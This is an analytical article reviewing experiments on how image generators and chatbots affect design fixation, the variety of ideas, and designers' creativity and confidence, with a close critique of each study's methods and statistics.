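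Xiao and colleagues found that students' general creative self-efficacy fell after using AI, relative to the ArchDaily group, but they didn't test the students' design skill without AI. The poster experiments could have measured that skill directly by having every participant design a second poster, for a different county, without AI.

If the slowdown comes from giving up a practised method, it should fade over months as designers get used to the generator. By then they may have spent much less time sketching, colouring and refining by hand, and could be slower or less skilled at it.

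## Sketching with AI images in view: design fixation

Students in Hou and colleagues' first poster experiment tried more ideas when they had an image generator, which fits the hope that AI relieves design fixation. In other experiments, people who sketched with AI images in view had fewer ideas, or stayed closer to an example in the brief.

### How researchers measure copying

David Jansson and Steven Smith named design fixation in 1991, describing it as "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts". They gave student designers problems such as a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable, spill-proof coffee cup. Some students also received a picture of an existing solution, while the others had only the written problem.

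The two groups produced about the same number of designs, but the students with a picture made designs more like it. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment in which the designs of participants with a picture were also less varied and less original.

Researchers usually measure fixation by counting copied features. For the bicycle rack, an online outline of the 1991 paper *Design fixation* lists top-mounted designs, suction cups and tyre railings. Many people would sensibly put a rack on top of the car without seeing an example, so the count means little without a comparison group. Such features are more common among people who saw them in a picture, and this difference is the evidence of fixation. *Idea fixation in design* recounts that students repeated even features that were explicitly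 badly designed, so good sense is a poor explanation for some of the copying.

### The first test with an image generator

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues asked 60 people with some experience of visual design to sketch avatars for a kind, caring and intelligent chatbot. The participants had 20 minutes to draw as many different ideas as they could on paper. Everyone's brief included a picture of a robot, labelled as an example for reference only. The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to work without aid, 20 to use Google's image search and 20 to use Midjourney V4, the current version in May 2023.

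The robot had 14 features that the researchers had chosen in advance. Two raters who didn't know the aims of the experiment counted how many appeared in each sketch:

$$\text{fixation score}=\frac{\text{features repeated from the example}}{\text{features in the example}}$$

One participant's sketch of a woman's face had eyes, a mouth and ears in common with the robot, which would give a score of 3/14, or about 0.21. Almost any character with a face would score that much, so a low score doesn't show whether someone looked at the example.

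Two raters also sorted all 277 sketches into 83 kinds. A person's variety depended on how many kinds they drew, and their originality depended on how few other participants drew the same kinds. The table converts the paper's estimates into plainer units.

| Measure | No aid | Image search | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot features in a typical sketch (out of 14) | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Sketches per person | 5.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
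| Kinds of idea per person | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Other participants who drew the same kind of idea | 14% | 15% | 17% |

The clearest result is that people copied more when they had pictures to look at. A typical sketch made with Midjourney included about one and a half more of the robot's features than one made without pictures, with a plausible range from about half a feature to nearly three. Midjourney and image search differed by only about 0.3 features, far less than the uncertainty in either estimate, although Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues conclude that Midjourney caused more fixation. The experiment therefore supports a warning about looking at pictures while sketching, but gives little reason to think AI pictures are worse than Google's.

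The evidence that Midjourney reduced the number and variety of ideas is weaker. The researchers put the probability of a reduction at 76% for number and 86% for variety, but both estimates are also compatible with no effect. Image search reduced the number of sketches more than Midjourney did. The effect on originality was more certain, but so small that the researchers call it negligible.

Much of any drop in the number of ideas probably came from lost drawing time, since participants had to write prompts and wait for the pictures within the same 20 minutes. Once the researchers accounted for sketching time, Midjourney had no clear effect on how many ideas people drew. Designers with more time might not lose any ideas this way.

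### Prompts that repeat the brief

The 20 people who used Midjourney wrote 117 prompts, averaging only 3.5 words each. About 44% of the prompts contained a word from the brief, such as "kind" or "caring". More than half contained "robot", "chatbot" or "chatbox". One person began with "kind loving caring robot". Midjourney returned four images for each prompt, and 44% of all the images showed humanoid robots similar to the one in the example.

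These participants were asking for more of what they already had in mind. The person designing theatre posters could easily do the same. If their first idea for *Macbeth* is a misty castle, they may ask for "Macbeth, dark castle, mist" and get four misty castles. They can compare the towers and shades of grey, but they haven't asked for or seen a different idea, such as a banquet with an empty chair.

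Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues compared 82 sketches with the images participants had generated just before drawing them. Sketches tended to have more of the robot's features when the images did too, with a correlation of 0.56. Copying could explain this correlation, but it could also arise if people already set on drawing a robot asked for images of robots and then drew one, even if the images had no influence. Participants' comments are better evidence of copying. One described copying an image and then "tweaking" it a little.

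The fixation score also misses copying from anything other than the example. One participant typed "goddess", then drew three similar women's faces that closely resembled Midjourney's pictures. The sketches had little in common with the example robot, so they scored low for fixation. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this "fixation displacement", because the participant fixated on the AI's images instead of the example.

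Another participant used the tool more freely, starting with prompts such as "dragon", moving to the idea of intelligence, drawing a robot inspired by Einstein, and then dropping the robot for an abstract design. The same generator can therefore help someone move away from the example, at least if they are willing to ask for things the brief doesn't mention.

### Chairs drawn with and without AI

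In *Stimulating or constraining creativity?*, Lin and Xie (2026) had 41 second-year product design students in China draw ideas for chairs. Each student worked for ten minutes without aid, ten with the image search Baidu Images and ten with the AI assistant Doubao, in an order that varied between students. Before using Doubao, they had a five-minute lesson in writing prompts. About 61% of the students had never used generative AI to find design ideas.

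Three experts rated the drawings on a scale from 1 to 5 without knowing how each student had worked. The number of ideas is a count. Students rated how well each method supported them on a scale from 1 to 7. The table combines the paper's averages for two subgroups.

| Measure | No aid | Image search | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Flexibility (variety of ideas) | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
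| Originality | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Elaboration (level of detail) | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Felt ease of use | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Felt support for exploring | 4.7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Felt immersion | 4.7 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Felt that the result was worth the effort | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

Students had fewer and less varied ideas with AI than with image search or unaided. Originality was highest with image search, significantly higher than with AI or unaided work. Lin and Xie don't report the 0.3-point difference in originality between AI and unaided work as significant, so it remains unclear whether AI was worse than working unaided.

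Lin and Xie suggest that searching makes people work harder. A student has to choose search terms, compare real chairs and combine parts of them, while a generator immediately supplies a finished combination. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure how students thought. Lin and Xie also acknowledge that AI may have been at a disadvantage because ten minutes is a short time to write prompts, wait for pictures and draw. The time limit can easily explain the smaller number of ideas. It can also explain some of the loss in variety, because two chairs can't cover as many kinds as three.

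### A cultural product designed in two ways

A second experiment gave students more time and had more mixed results. In *Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in early-stage design ideation* (2026), Yu-Ju Lin had 32 design students in Taiwan develop a temple-inspired product for young people. Each student worked for an hour without AI and, on a separate class date, for an hour with ChatGPT-4o and Midjourney v6. Half of the students used AI first.

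Three experts read through each student's notes, sketches, prompts and AI responses, and scored six aspects of the work from 1 to 5.

| Criterion | What it covers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem framing | Clear definition of the problem | 2.94 | 4.64 |
| Mechanism | Breadth of ways of finding ideas | 2.99 | 4.48 |
| Evaluator perspective | Visible comparison and justification of ideas | 3.26 | 4.25 |
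| Creator perspective | Distinctiveness and originality | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Proposed solution strategies | Clear, feasible plans for realising ideas | 4.22 | 3.67 |
| Innovation | Breakthrough potential and relevance to users or the market | 4.66 | 3.40 |

All six differences are statistically significant. The work with AI scored half a point higher for creator perspective but 1.3 points lower for innovation, and both criteria involve originality. Someone who quoted only one of these rows could claim either that AI makes students' ideas more original or that it makes them less original.

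The ratings may also reflect the materials more than the students' ideas. ChatGPT readily states a problem neatly and compares several options, so a folder containing its answers will tend to look strong on framing and comparison. The raters could recognise AI work from its text and images, and they may have marked it down for innovation if they expected it to be conventional.

The students also turned one idea from each session into a concept sheet with a title, a short description and a picture. Experts rated the sheets for form, material, colour, pattern and style. After correction for multiple tests, none of the five ratings differed significantly between sheets made with and without AI, although the AI sheets could include Midjourney pictures. The largest difference was in style, where sheets made without AI scored 4.02 and those made with AI scored 3.77. The raters agreed much less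 about the sheets than about the earlier materials (0.54, compared with 0.95), so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

Some students worked with AI first and unaided second, so a large loss of ability might have shown up as a difference between the two orders. Lin found no significant difference, but with 16 students in each order, the comparison could reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or more. The students also worked on the same brief both times, so ideas remembered from the AI session could have helped them in the unaided one and hidden a loss.

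### Feeling supported and having better ideas

In both experiments, students felt better supported with AI than without it. Lin's students rated their understanding and organisation of the task at 4.67 out of 5 with AI and 4.08 without it. For help with producing and developing ideas, the scores were 4.44 and 4.06. They also enjoyed the work more with AI.

These feelings can be accurate and still be a poor guide to the quality of the ideas. A generator may make it easier to begin, and some of Lin and Xie's students said it helped when they were stuck. The students felt equally well supported in exploring with AI and with image search, and less so without aid. But the experts found the least variety in the AI drawings, and about the same variety in the drawings made with image search and those made without aid. Looking through many pictures may feel like exploring, even when few of them lead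 to a new idea on paper.

Some of the students' judgments were accurate. They felt the result was most worth the effort with image search, which also earned the highest originality scores. Of the 41 students, 27 preferred working without aid, and only six preferred AI. Many said working without aid let them draw on their own experience of chairs, such as what was comfortable or easy to clean. Some said they had changed their ideas to fit the AI's suggestions.

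Neither paper reports whether the students who felt most supported were also those whose work improved most, so it is unclear whether an individual designer can take feeling supported as a sign that AI is helping.

### Galleries that include poor designs

Some researchers think the solution to design fixation is to show designers more varied suggestions. In the Swansea University press release *Can AI make us more creative?* (2025), the computer scientist Sean Walton describes an experiment in which galleries of varied designs, "including bad ones", helped people move beyond their first assumptions. The evidence for this is weaker than the press release suggests.

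The experiment used an online game in which people design a simple two-dimensional car to travel as far as possible in 30 seconds. The game uses an evolutionary algorithm, not an image generator. The algorithm repeatedly tests a set of cars, then combines and alters the better ones to make the next set. Players can edit the cars themselves, watch the algorithm work or open galleries of cars it has already tested.

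A method called MAP-Elites fills most of the galleries. It sorts the tested cars by a property such as average wheel size, then keeps the best car in each size range. The best car with tiny wheels stays in the gallery even if it travels half as far as one with large wheels. For comparison, another gallery shows cars picked at random from all those tested.

*Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces?* (Walton, Evans and colleagues, 2024), the first version of their paper, analysed 808 sessions recorded over a month in 2022. In half the sessions, the player only watched. In the rest, players who opened at least one gallery ended with a car 373% better than the best in the algorithm's first set, compared with 197% for players who opened none.

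However, the players chose whether to open a gallery. Those who did played for about 23 minutes on average, while the others played for about nine. The algorithm keeps improving the cars whatever the player does, and even when players only watched, the best car improved by 124%. An interested player would probably have stayed longer, opened more of the menus and ended with a better car, even if the galleries had no effect.

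Walton and colleagues also found no convincing evidence that the MAP-Elites galleries helped more than the random one, and suggested that a mixture of both might work best. In their smaller study of 12 engineering students, one student deliberately picked poorly performing cars to explore new ideas, which gives some support for including poor designs. But the first version of the paper doesn't measure how much players copied or how varied their own cars were, so it can't show that the galleries prevented fixation.

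The published version, *From Metrics to Meaning* by Walton, Evans and colleagues, is more positive. It concludes that seeing the MAP-Elites galleries made people more engaged and that this led to better designs. To establish that, researchers would need to randomly choose who sees a gallery and compare people who play for the same length of time.

### Why AI images might widen or narrow the search

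Differences in time and scoring may explain some of the disagreement with the poster experiments. Hou and colleagues' students spent about twice as long on ideation when they had AI, while the people sketching avatars and chairs had a fixed number of minutes. If each prompt takes a minute to write and review, someone who uses six prompts in a 20-minute session loses almost a third of their drawing time. Judges of the early poster ideas could also see generated pictures, whereas the avatars and chairs were all sketches on paper, so an AI image helped with those tasks only if it led someone to draw a better sketch.

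Images also differ in how finished they look. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw only parts of photographs were less fixated than those who saw whole ones. A designer has to interpret a blurred shape, which could be a chair back, a wave or a leaf, whereas in a glossy picture of a chair the legs, fabric and lighting are already decided. But finish can't be the whole explanation, because students had their most original ideas when they could search for photographs of real chairs, which also look finished.

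Variety may explain that result better. An image search can return chairs by many designers, made for many purposes, while an image generator usually returns a few versions of one request. The students in Lin and Xie's study described Doubao's chairs as rather standardised. But Lin and Xie didn't measure how varied the two sets of pictures were, and image search didn't give the same benefit to the people sketching avatars.

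The timing of the images may also matter. People who sketch first have some ideas of their own before they see generated images, and a generator could then help when those ideas run out. One of the engineering students found the car galleries most useful after their own changes had stopped improving the car. But Walton and colleagues cite a study in which screen designers found suggestions most useful at the beginning. In the avatar experiment, the Midjourney group drew only 10 of its 92 sketches before entering a prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about using AI later.

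The wording of the prompts seems the most likely cause of the fixation in the avatar experiment, because so many people asked for the robot they had just seen. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues suggest that the tool could help by reinterpreting the brief or mixing unrelated ideas into a prompt. Researchers could test whether prompts are the cause by showing some designers images from their own prompts and others images from a stranger's prompts for the same brief. If the second group copied the example less, that would point to what designers ask for, and they could reduce fixation by changing their prompts without waiting for a better generator.

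## Stories, product ideas and screen designs that become more alike

A designer who keeps giving an image generator similar prompts narrows their own search. If many designers use the same generator, their designs may also start to look alike. Most of the evidence about this similarity across designers comes from studies of writing, and later studies usually build on Doshi and Hauser's experiment with very short stories.

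### Better stories that resemble one another

Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. About a third, chosen at random, wrote without AI. Another third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Nearly nine in ten of the writers who were offered AI used it. 600 readers rated the stories on nine-point scales, without knowing which writers had been offered AI.

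| Difference from writers without AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Rated novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Rated usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0 to 100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

Before writing, the participants took the Divergent Association Task, in which people name ten words that are as different in meaning as possible. Among low scorers, access to five AI ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, making their stories about as good as those of high scorers. High scorers gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser found no sign that AI ideas made the best stories better than what the most creative people wrote alone.

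The increase in similarity is statistically clear, but its size is hard to judge. The most and least typical stories by unaided writers were 8.1 points apart, and the increase is about a tenth of that range.

### A gain for each writer and a loss for the group

Doshi and Hauser compare this result to a social dilemma, in which each person does best by doing something that leaves the group worse off. Writers who learn that AI ideas raise their ratings have a reason to use them, but the range of stories narrows as more writers do so.

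Whether this is a true dilemma depends on who bears the cost of sameness. Suppose 20 poster designers work in one city. In this invented example, a generator adds 3 points to the value of a designer's poster, but every other designer who uses it takes 0.2 points away, because the posters look alike. With *k* other users, each user's net gain is

$$3-0.2k$$

Designers who draw by hand still stand out, so their value doesn't change.

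| Designers using the generator | Net gain for each user | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 12.8 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | −0.8 | −16.0 |

The total gain is largest with eight users, but a ninth designer would still benefit from adopting the generator. Designers keep adopting it until there are about 16 users, when a generated poster is worth no more than a hand-drawn one and the total gain has fallen to zero.

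The outcome is worse, and becomes a social dilemma, if sameness also harms designers who draw by hand, perhaps because passers-by stop looking at posters altogether. Each designer is then 3 points better off with the generator whatever the others do, so all 20 use it and each ends up 0.8 points worse off than if nobody had.

Doshi and Hauser's data can't show which case applies to fiction. Their readers rated stories one at a time and never had to choose among similar ones, so the experiment measured how similar the stories were but not whether that similarity harms anyone.

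### The pooled estimate

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined the experiments they could find up to May 2025. People with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creative performance than people without it, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33).

The diversity estimate is based on only six comparisons from four studies, with 1,017 participants. Leaving out one outlier reduces the loss to 0.66. The results vary so much that the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from a loss of 2.5 to a gain of 0.8, by a rough calculation from the paper's figures. One of the four studies compared stories by people with stories by 60 language models, and apparently included no people writing with AI help.

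The confidence interval is probably also too narrow. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, point out that similarity scores within a group aren't independent, because each text's score depends on all the others. Standard tests treat them as independent and so understate the uncertainty. The pooled result is decent evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 made people's writing more alike, but it is little help in predicting how much more alike a given group of designers' work would become today.

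AI-assisted work could become more alike for at least three reasons: everyone uses the same model, people paste the model's text into their own work, or the first suggestion they see influences their later ideas. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, switching between models won't help much if different models make similar suggestions.

### The same model for everyone

A language model often gives similar answers when many people ask it the same thing. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* compares 200 product ideas from business students with 200 from GPT-4. The brief was a product for college students costing at most $50. The students came up with their ideas in 2021, before chatbots were common.

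| Measure | Students | GPT-4, brief only | GPT-4, shown good examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average purchase intent | 40% | 46% | 49% |
| Average rated novelty | 41% | 37% | 36% |
| Average similarity of two ideas (cosine) | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

GPT-4 also supplied 35 of the 40 ideas people most wanted to buy. But nobody worked with the AI on these ideas, so the comparison shows how similar its suggestions are, not what a designer would develop from them.

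The researchers then combined 25 ideas from each of four models made by different companies. The average distance between ideas was 0.763, close to the students' 0.773, which suggests that relying on one model causes some of the sameness. However, the most varied of the four models reached 0.756 by itself, so mixing models was only slightly better than using that one alone. The choice of model made a larger difference, since o3-mini, the least varied model tested, scored only 0.495, partly because it repeatedly proposed desk organisers.

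Some of the missing variety may not have been worth much, because many of the students' unusual ideas were products that few people wanted. The further a student's idea was from the nearest AI idea, the less people wanted to buy it. Students and GPT-4 also produced equal numbers of ideas that were above the median for both novelty and purchase intent.

Switching models may help less with screen design. *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 recent models on 160 briefs for screens such as dashboards and settings pages. Every model met more than 90% of the requirements on average. The best model met 99.2%, compared with 98.0% for human designers. All the authors work for Kombai, which sells AI tools for this kind of design.

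Rusia and colleagues scored how much the layouts and colour schemes of two screens differed, ignoring changes such as new wording or icons. In a check with 100 pairs of screens, the score was reasonably good at separating pairs that people considered distinct from the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more distinct, pairs of designs made for the same brief by two companies' models averaged 0.59. Pairs with one human design and one model design averaged 0.76.

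So models from competing companies tend to produce similar screens, at least with default settings and a single plain prompt. A settings page may have a more standard form than a new product does. Designers follow conventions too, so their screens might also resemble one another, but Rusia and colleagues didn't compare several designers working on the same brief. The 0.76 shows only that human screens differ from the models' screens.

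Each model also designed the same kind of screen for two different businesses. Pairs of designs from the same model averaged 0.58 for distinctness, compared with 0.90 for pairs of human designs. The gap may be inflated because different people could have made the two human designs in a pair, and the designers were adapting published examples.

How distinctive a design looks depends on what it is compared with. GPT-6 Astra's screens differed most from those of other models but changed least from one business to another. A freelancer who chose it to stand out from competitors might give all their clients much the same screen.

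### Text kept from the AI's draft

Doshi and Hauser's writers couldn't discuss their story with the AI or ask it for changes. In two studies, Jo and Raghavan gave half the participants a chatbot, GPT-5 mini, to use as they liked. In the first, 200 people planned a short story for up to five minutes without AI and then had about 20 minutes to write it. In the second, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Most of those who had the chatbot asked it for at least one complete draft.

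The chatbot's first drafts were very similar to one another, and many of the stories began with "I woke up in". People changed the drafts a great deal before submitting them. Averaged over seven embedding models, the first drafts were 43% more similar to one another than the submitted texts were. The submitted texts were still more alike than those written without AI, and the difference was statistically significant in 19 of 28 tests. In the story study, the final wording varied about as much among people who used AI as among those who didn't, so the remaining similarity was mostly in content and style.

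Jo and Raghavan measured copying as the share of each final text made up of word sequences that had first appeared in the chatbot's answers. They used ten-word sequences for the stories and three-word sequences for the shorter pitches. Writers who copied less than the median amount produced stories about as varied as those written without AI, while those who copied more produced stories that were clearly more alike.

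This makes copying a likely cause of the sameness, but people chose how much to copy. Someone who would have written a conventional story anyway may be happier with a conventional draft, and so copy more of it. Copying also can't be the whole explanation, because Doshi and Hauser stopped writers from pasting in GPT-4's ideas and the writers' stories still became more alike.

More practice with AI didn't seem to solve the problem. People who had used AI more before the study tended to keep more of its text, and Jo and Raghavan saw no substantial difference in how sophisticated their prompts were.

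### Rewards for standing out

Jo and Raghavan also varied what people were paid for. They told half the story writers to imagine a competition with thousands of entries, with bonuses for the most original work. The other half imagined an introductory writing class, with bonuses for a good grade. The camera study had a similar split between originality and quality.

When people had AI, rewarding originality made their camera pitches more varied on six of the seven embedding measures. In the story study, the differences were in the same direction on most measures but weren't significant. Even with the reward, assisted writing was still less varied than unaided writing. People rewarded for originality kept less of the chatbot's text. In the typical camera pitch, 67% of the three-word sequences came from the chatbot, compared with 87% when quality was rewarded. A language model that graded the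 texts rated theirs slightly lower on technical quality.

The instructions changed along with the bonuses, so the extra variety may have come from the money or from being told to stand out. If the instruction alone is enough, a theatre could get more distinctive posters by asking for them in the brief.

An Italian laboratory experiment found that how participants were paid had little effect. Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, asked 360 people, mostly students, what they would create if they could do so just by thinking. Each wrote about 150 words, with or without ChatGPT. Some earned more for a higher creativity rating, some competed in groups of four where only the top-rated writer was paid for the text, and some entered a lottery unrelated to performance.

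On a ten-point scale, ratings were 0.10 points higher with the competition than with the lottery, and 0.05 points lower with payment per point. Neither difference was significant, and pay didn't significantly change how people used ChatGPT. The competition estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4. For comparison, access to ChatGPT raised ratings by 0.4 points.

These results are compatible with Jo and Raghavan's, because Atzori and colleagues paid people for high ratings rather than for being different from others, and didn't measure how varied the texts were. Texts that overlapped more with ChatGPT's answers tended to receive higher ratings, so someone paid by rating has little reason to move away from the AI's wording, even if everyone else is using it too. A theatre that pays for the best-liked poster may likewise get another misty castle. Paying for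 a poster unlike its neighbours' would give the designer a reason to keep looking for other ideas.

### Starting from the AI's idea

A suggestion can also influence people who copy none of its wording, an effect called anchoring. Doshi and Hauser measured how similar each story was to a GPT-4 idea on the same topic. Stories written without AI averaged 82.9 out of 100 when compared with a randomly chosen idea. Stories by people with access to AI scored about 4 points higher, and nearly all of these were compared with the first idea the writer had received. So the writers followed the suggestions to some extent.

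Anchoring makes a group's work more alike when the starting points are similar. If each designer in the city began from a different, randomly chosen photograph, the posters would vary even if each stayed close to its photograph. But when everyone asks one model, the starting points are often similar, which makes the two causes hard to separate.

One way to study anchoring is to vary who comes up with the idea. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that earlier research rarely varied the stage at which the person contributes. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) varied it in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on a second day. On the second day, they randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working.

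| Idea and outline | Drafting and editing | Similarity to the group's average story | Approximate similarity of two stories | Similarity of genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student (first day) | Student | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Student | ChatGPT | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Both | Both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The fourth column isn't in the paper. If every embedding *x* has length 1, as is usual, the average similarity to the group's mean embedding is the square root of the average similarity between pairs:

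$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\cos(\mathbf{x}_i,\bar{\mathbf{x}})=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{x}_j)}$$

Squaring the third column therefore gives roughly the similarity of two stories picked at random. This means studies that use the group average, like Doshi and Hauser's, can't be compared directly with studies that use pairs, like the one on product ideas.

Stories were most alike when ChatGPT supplied the idea and the students only accepted or rejected what it wrote. On average, these stories mixed more genres than the unaided ones (4.1 compared with 3.5), but as a group they varied less in genre. When students helped find the idea, genres were as varied as on the first day.

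Even when the students came up with the idea and wrote the outline alone, their stories were more alike than those they wrote without AI on the first day. ChatGPT's drafting probably contributed to this, but the day without AI always came first, so comparisons between the days are less reliable than the randomised comparisons among the three groups on the second day.

In this experiment, greater variety did not come with lower quality. From the first day to the second, the change in overall ratings was 0.43 points worse on a seven-point scale for students who only approved ChatGPT's work than for those who shared the work throughout. The three groups took about the same time. However, the students who only approved ChatGPT's work were told to contribute no ideas, and few writers would choose to work that way.

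These results are consistent with anchoring, but they don't show that it caused the similarity. Students who only approved ChatGPT's stories also handed in its text, so copying and the shared model could explain the similarity equally well. A direct test would show all writers the same AI suggestions, but have half of them write down their own idea first. If that half wrote more varied stories, it would suggest that starting with your own idea helps keep work varied, and designers could sketch for ten minutes before opening the generator.

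### Similar work from equally able people

Suppose four designers can each think of the same four concepts for a *Macbeth* poster: a castle, a banquet, a dagger and a forest. Working alone, each happens to choose a different one. Then an image generator shows all of them an impressive castle, and they all choose the castle. The number of different concepts has fallen from four to one, although every designer can still think of the other three.

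Designers who have lost much of their skill might still produce varied work, since each could make a bad poster in a different way. The variety of a group's work is therefore a poor measure of how well any member would do alone. But if people's ideas stayed alike after they stopped using the tool, that would suggest it had a lasting influence on what comes to mind.

After the writing task, everyone in Atzori and colleagues' experiment took the Divergent Association Task, which the researchers used to measure each person's underlying creativity. Because people took it after the writing task, it is also close to a test of whether a session with ChatGPT affected their unaided ability. People who had been given access to ChatGPT scored 0.06 points lower than the others, on a test where scores had a standard deviation of about 5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.2 to +1.1 points,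 so an average effect of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation is unlikely.

That is mild evidence against a large immediate loss. But about a quarter of the people with access to ChatGPT never used it, the writing task was meant to take no more than 15 minutes, and naming ten unrelated words is very different from writing a story.

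## Designers tested straight after a session with AI

Atzori and colleagues gave people a short creativity test after a writing task. Fu and colleagues similarly tested designers right after they made advertisements with or without an image generator. Their experiment therefore measured the effects on both the advertisements and the designers' own creativity, but only over 25 minutes.

All 36 participants had some graphic design experience, and most were students or recent graduates. In each session they made one or two square advertisements for the new website of the Digital Youth Lab, a university research group. Every design had to include the group's name, a fixed line of text and a logo. In one session they used ChatGPT with the image generator DALL·E 3, and could fix the results in other programs. In the other they used their usual software, such as Photoshop or Canva, and could take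 stock pictures from the web, so the comparison is partly between generated and ready-made pictures. Half the participants had the AI session first.

### More creative, but no more useful

The table shows how much higher or lower the raters scored the designs made with AI. The 95% confidence intervals come from the paper's standard errors. The figures are in the statistical model's units, so they show the direction and certainty of each difference better than its size.

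| Rating | Five clients | 155 volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Creative | +0.81 (0.45 to 1.16) | +0.90 (0.61 to 1.19) |
| Unconventional ("weird") | +1.30 (0.92 to 1.68) | +0.66 (0.45 to 0.87) |
| Visually appealing | +0.26 (−0.10 to 0.62) | +0.45 (0.18 to 0.72) |
| Useful | +0.02 (−0.30 to 0.34) | 0.00 (−0.22 to 0.22) |
| Represents the organisation | −0.19 (−0.59 to 0.21) | Not asked |

The volunteers' whole interval for usefulness lies below their interval for creativity, so the gap between the two is real, even though the non-significant result for usefulness could by itself be due to too few ratings. Fu and colleagues call this gap a decoupling of novelty and usefulness.

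The clients' comments suggest a reason. They found the AI designs eye-catching and liked the bright colours, but they called several "too busy" and complained that they couldn't read the text. One client was disturbed by a picture in which someone who looked like an adult had a hand on a child. The clients also saw other advantages in the AI designs, such as a wider range of children and technologies, whereas some of the designs made without AI relied on stock pictures of a white human hand with a white robot hand.

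"Useful" here means that raters expected the advertisement to work, since nobody ran the campaign and counted clicks. Fu and colleagues cite a field study in which AI-made banner advertisements drew more clicks than those made by people. Unreadable text is also a fault of the generator, so a better one might raise usefulness. In Doshi and Hauser's study, AI raised the rated usefulness of writers' work as well as its novelty. When asked to pick their best design, 17 designers chose one made with AI and 19 chose one made without.

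### No overall change in tested ability

After each session, participants rated their mood and self-efficacy. They then took the Alternative Uses Test and had three minutes to solve anagrams. Fu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sessions on any of these measures.

This is weak evidence that ability was unharmed, because a study of 36 people would usually miss a loss smaller than about half a standard deviation. It counts mainly against a large after-effect, such as AI use leaving designers too bored or passive to think of uses for a bottle. It provides almost no evidence about lost skill, because a designer who works with a generator for 25 minutes misses at most 25 minutes of practice.

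The 12 participants who had never used generative AI for design listed more uses after the AI session (14.3 on average) than after the session without AI (12.5). Their answers also fell into more categories, 12.3 compared with 10.2. Both differences were statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03). The 24 participants with AI experience showed no significant difference.

There are two reasons to doubt this result. Fu and colleagues split the participants by AI experience and again by native language, which makes four subgroups. Eight outcomes in each give up to 32 comparisons, and one or two of them would be significant by chance alone. The two results also provide little more evidence than one would, because people who list more uses tend to cover more categories.

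The order of the sessions could also matter. Half of all 36 people began with AI, but the split among these 12 may have been uneven. Suppose eight of them had AI second, and practice adds two uses to everyone's second test. Even if AI had no effect, the AI average would be higher by 2 × (8 − 4)/12, or about 0.7 uses, which is more than a third of the reported gain.

Fu and colleagues also suggest that the benefit fades as people get used to the tools. To show that, they would have had to follow the newcomers over time, but they compared them with people who already had experience. They also didn't report a test of whether the two groups responded differently to AI. The newcomers' mood was no better after the AI session, which counts against excitement about a new tool as the explanation for a short-lived boost.

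### A laboratory building sketched twice

Self-efficacy didn't change among Fu and colleagues' designers, but it changed in Xiao and colleagues' architecture experiment. The students sketched a laboratory building unaided for 30 minutes, then spent another 30 minutes revising it with either DALL·E 3 or pictures of real buildings from ArchDaily. After each stage, they rated their own creativity and how demanding the work had been.

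| Average score (1 to 5) | AI group, before and after | ArchDaily group, before and after | Difference in change, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General creative self-efficacy | 3.80 → 3.57 | 3.54 → 3.74 | −0.54 (−1.07 to −0.02) |
| Self-efficacy for this task | 3.56 → 3.56 | 3.47 → 3.86 | −0.48 (−1.23 to 0.27) |
| Design performance | 2.82 → 2.90 | 2.92 → 2.79 | +0.58 (−0.48 to 1.64) |
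| Cognitive load | 2.78 → 2.84 | 2.79 → 2.88 | −0.07 (−0.74 to 0.60) |

General creative self-efficacy is the average of three statements, such as "I have a good imagination". Xiao and colleagues calculated the effect with difference-in-differences, dividing by the standard deviation of the first scores:

$$\frac{(3.574-3.796)-(3.741-3.537)}{0.785}=\frac{-0.222-0.204}{0.785}\approx-0.543$$

Xiao and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the AI group's drop in confidence. But the ArchDaily group's confidence rose by almost as much, which accounts for nearly half of the effect. Looking at real buildings may increase confidence, in which case some of the gap is a benefit of ArchDaily rather than a harm of AI.

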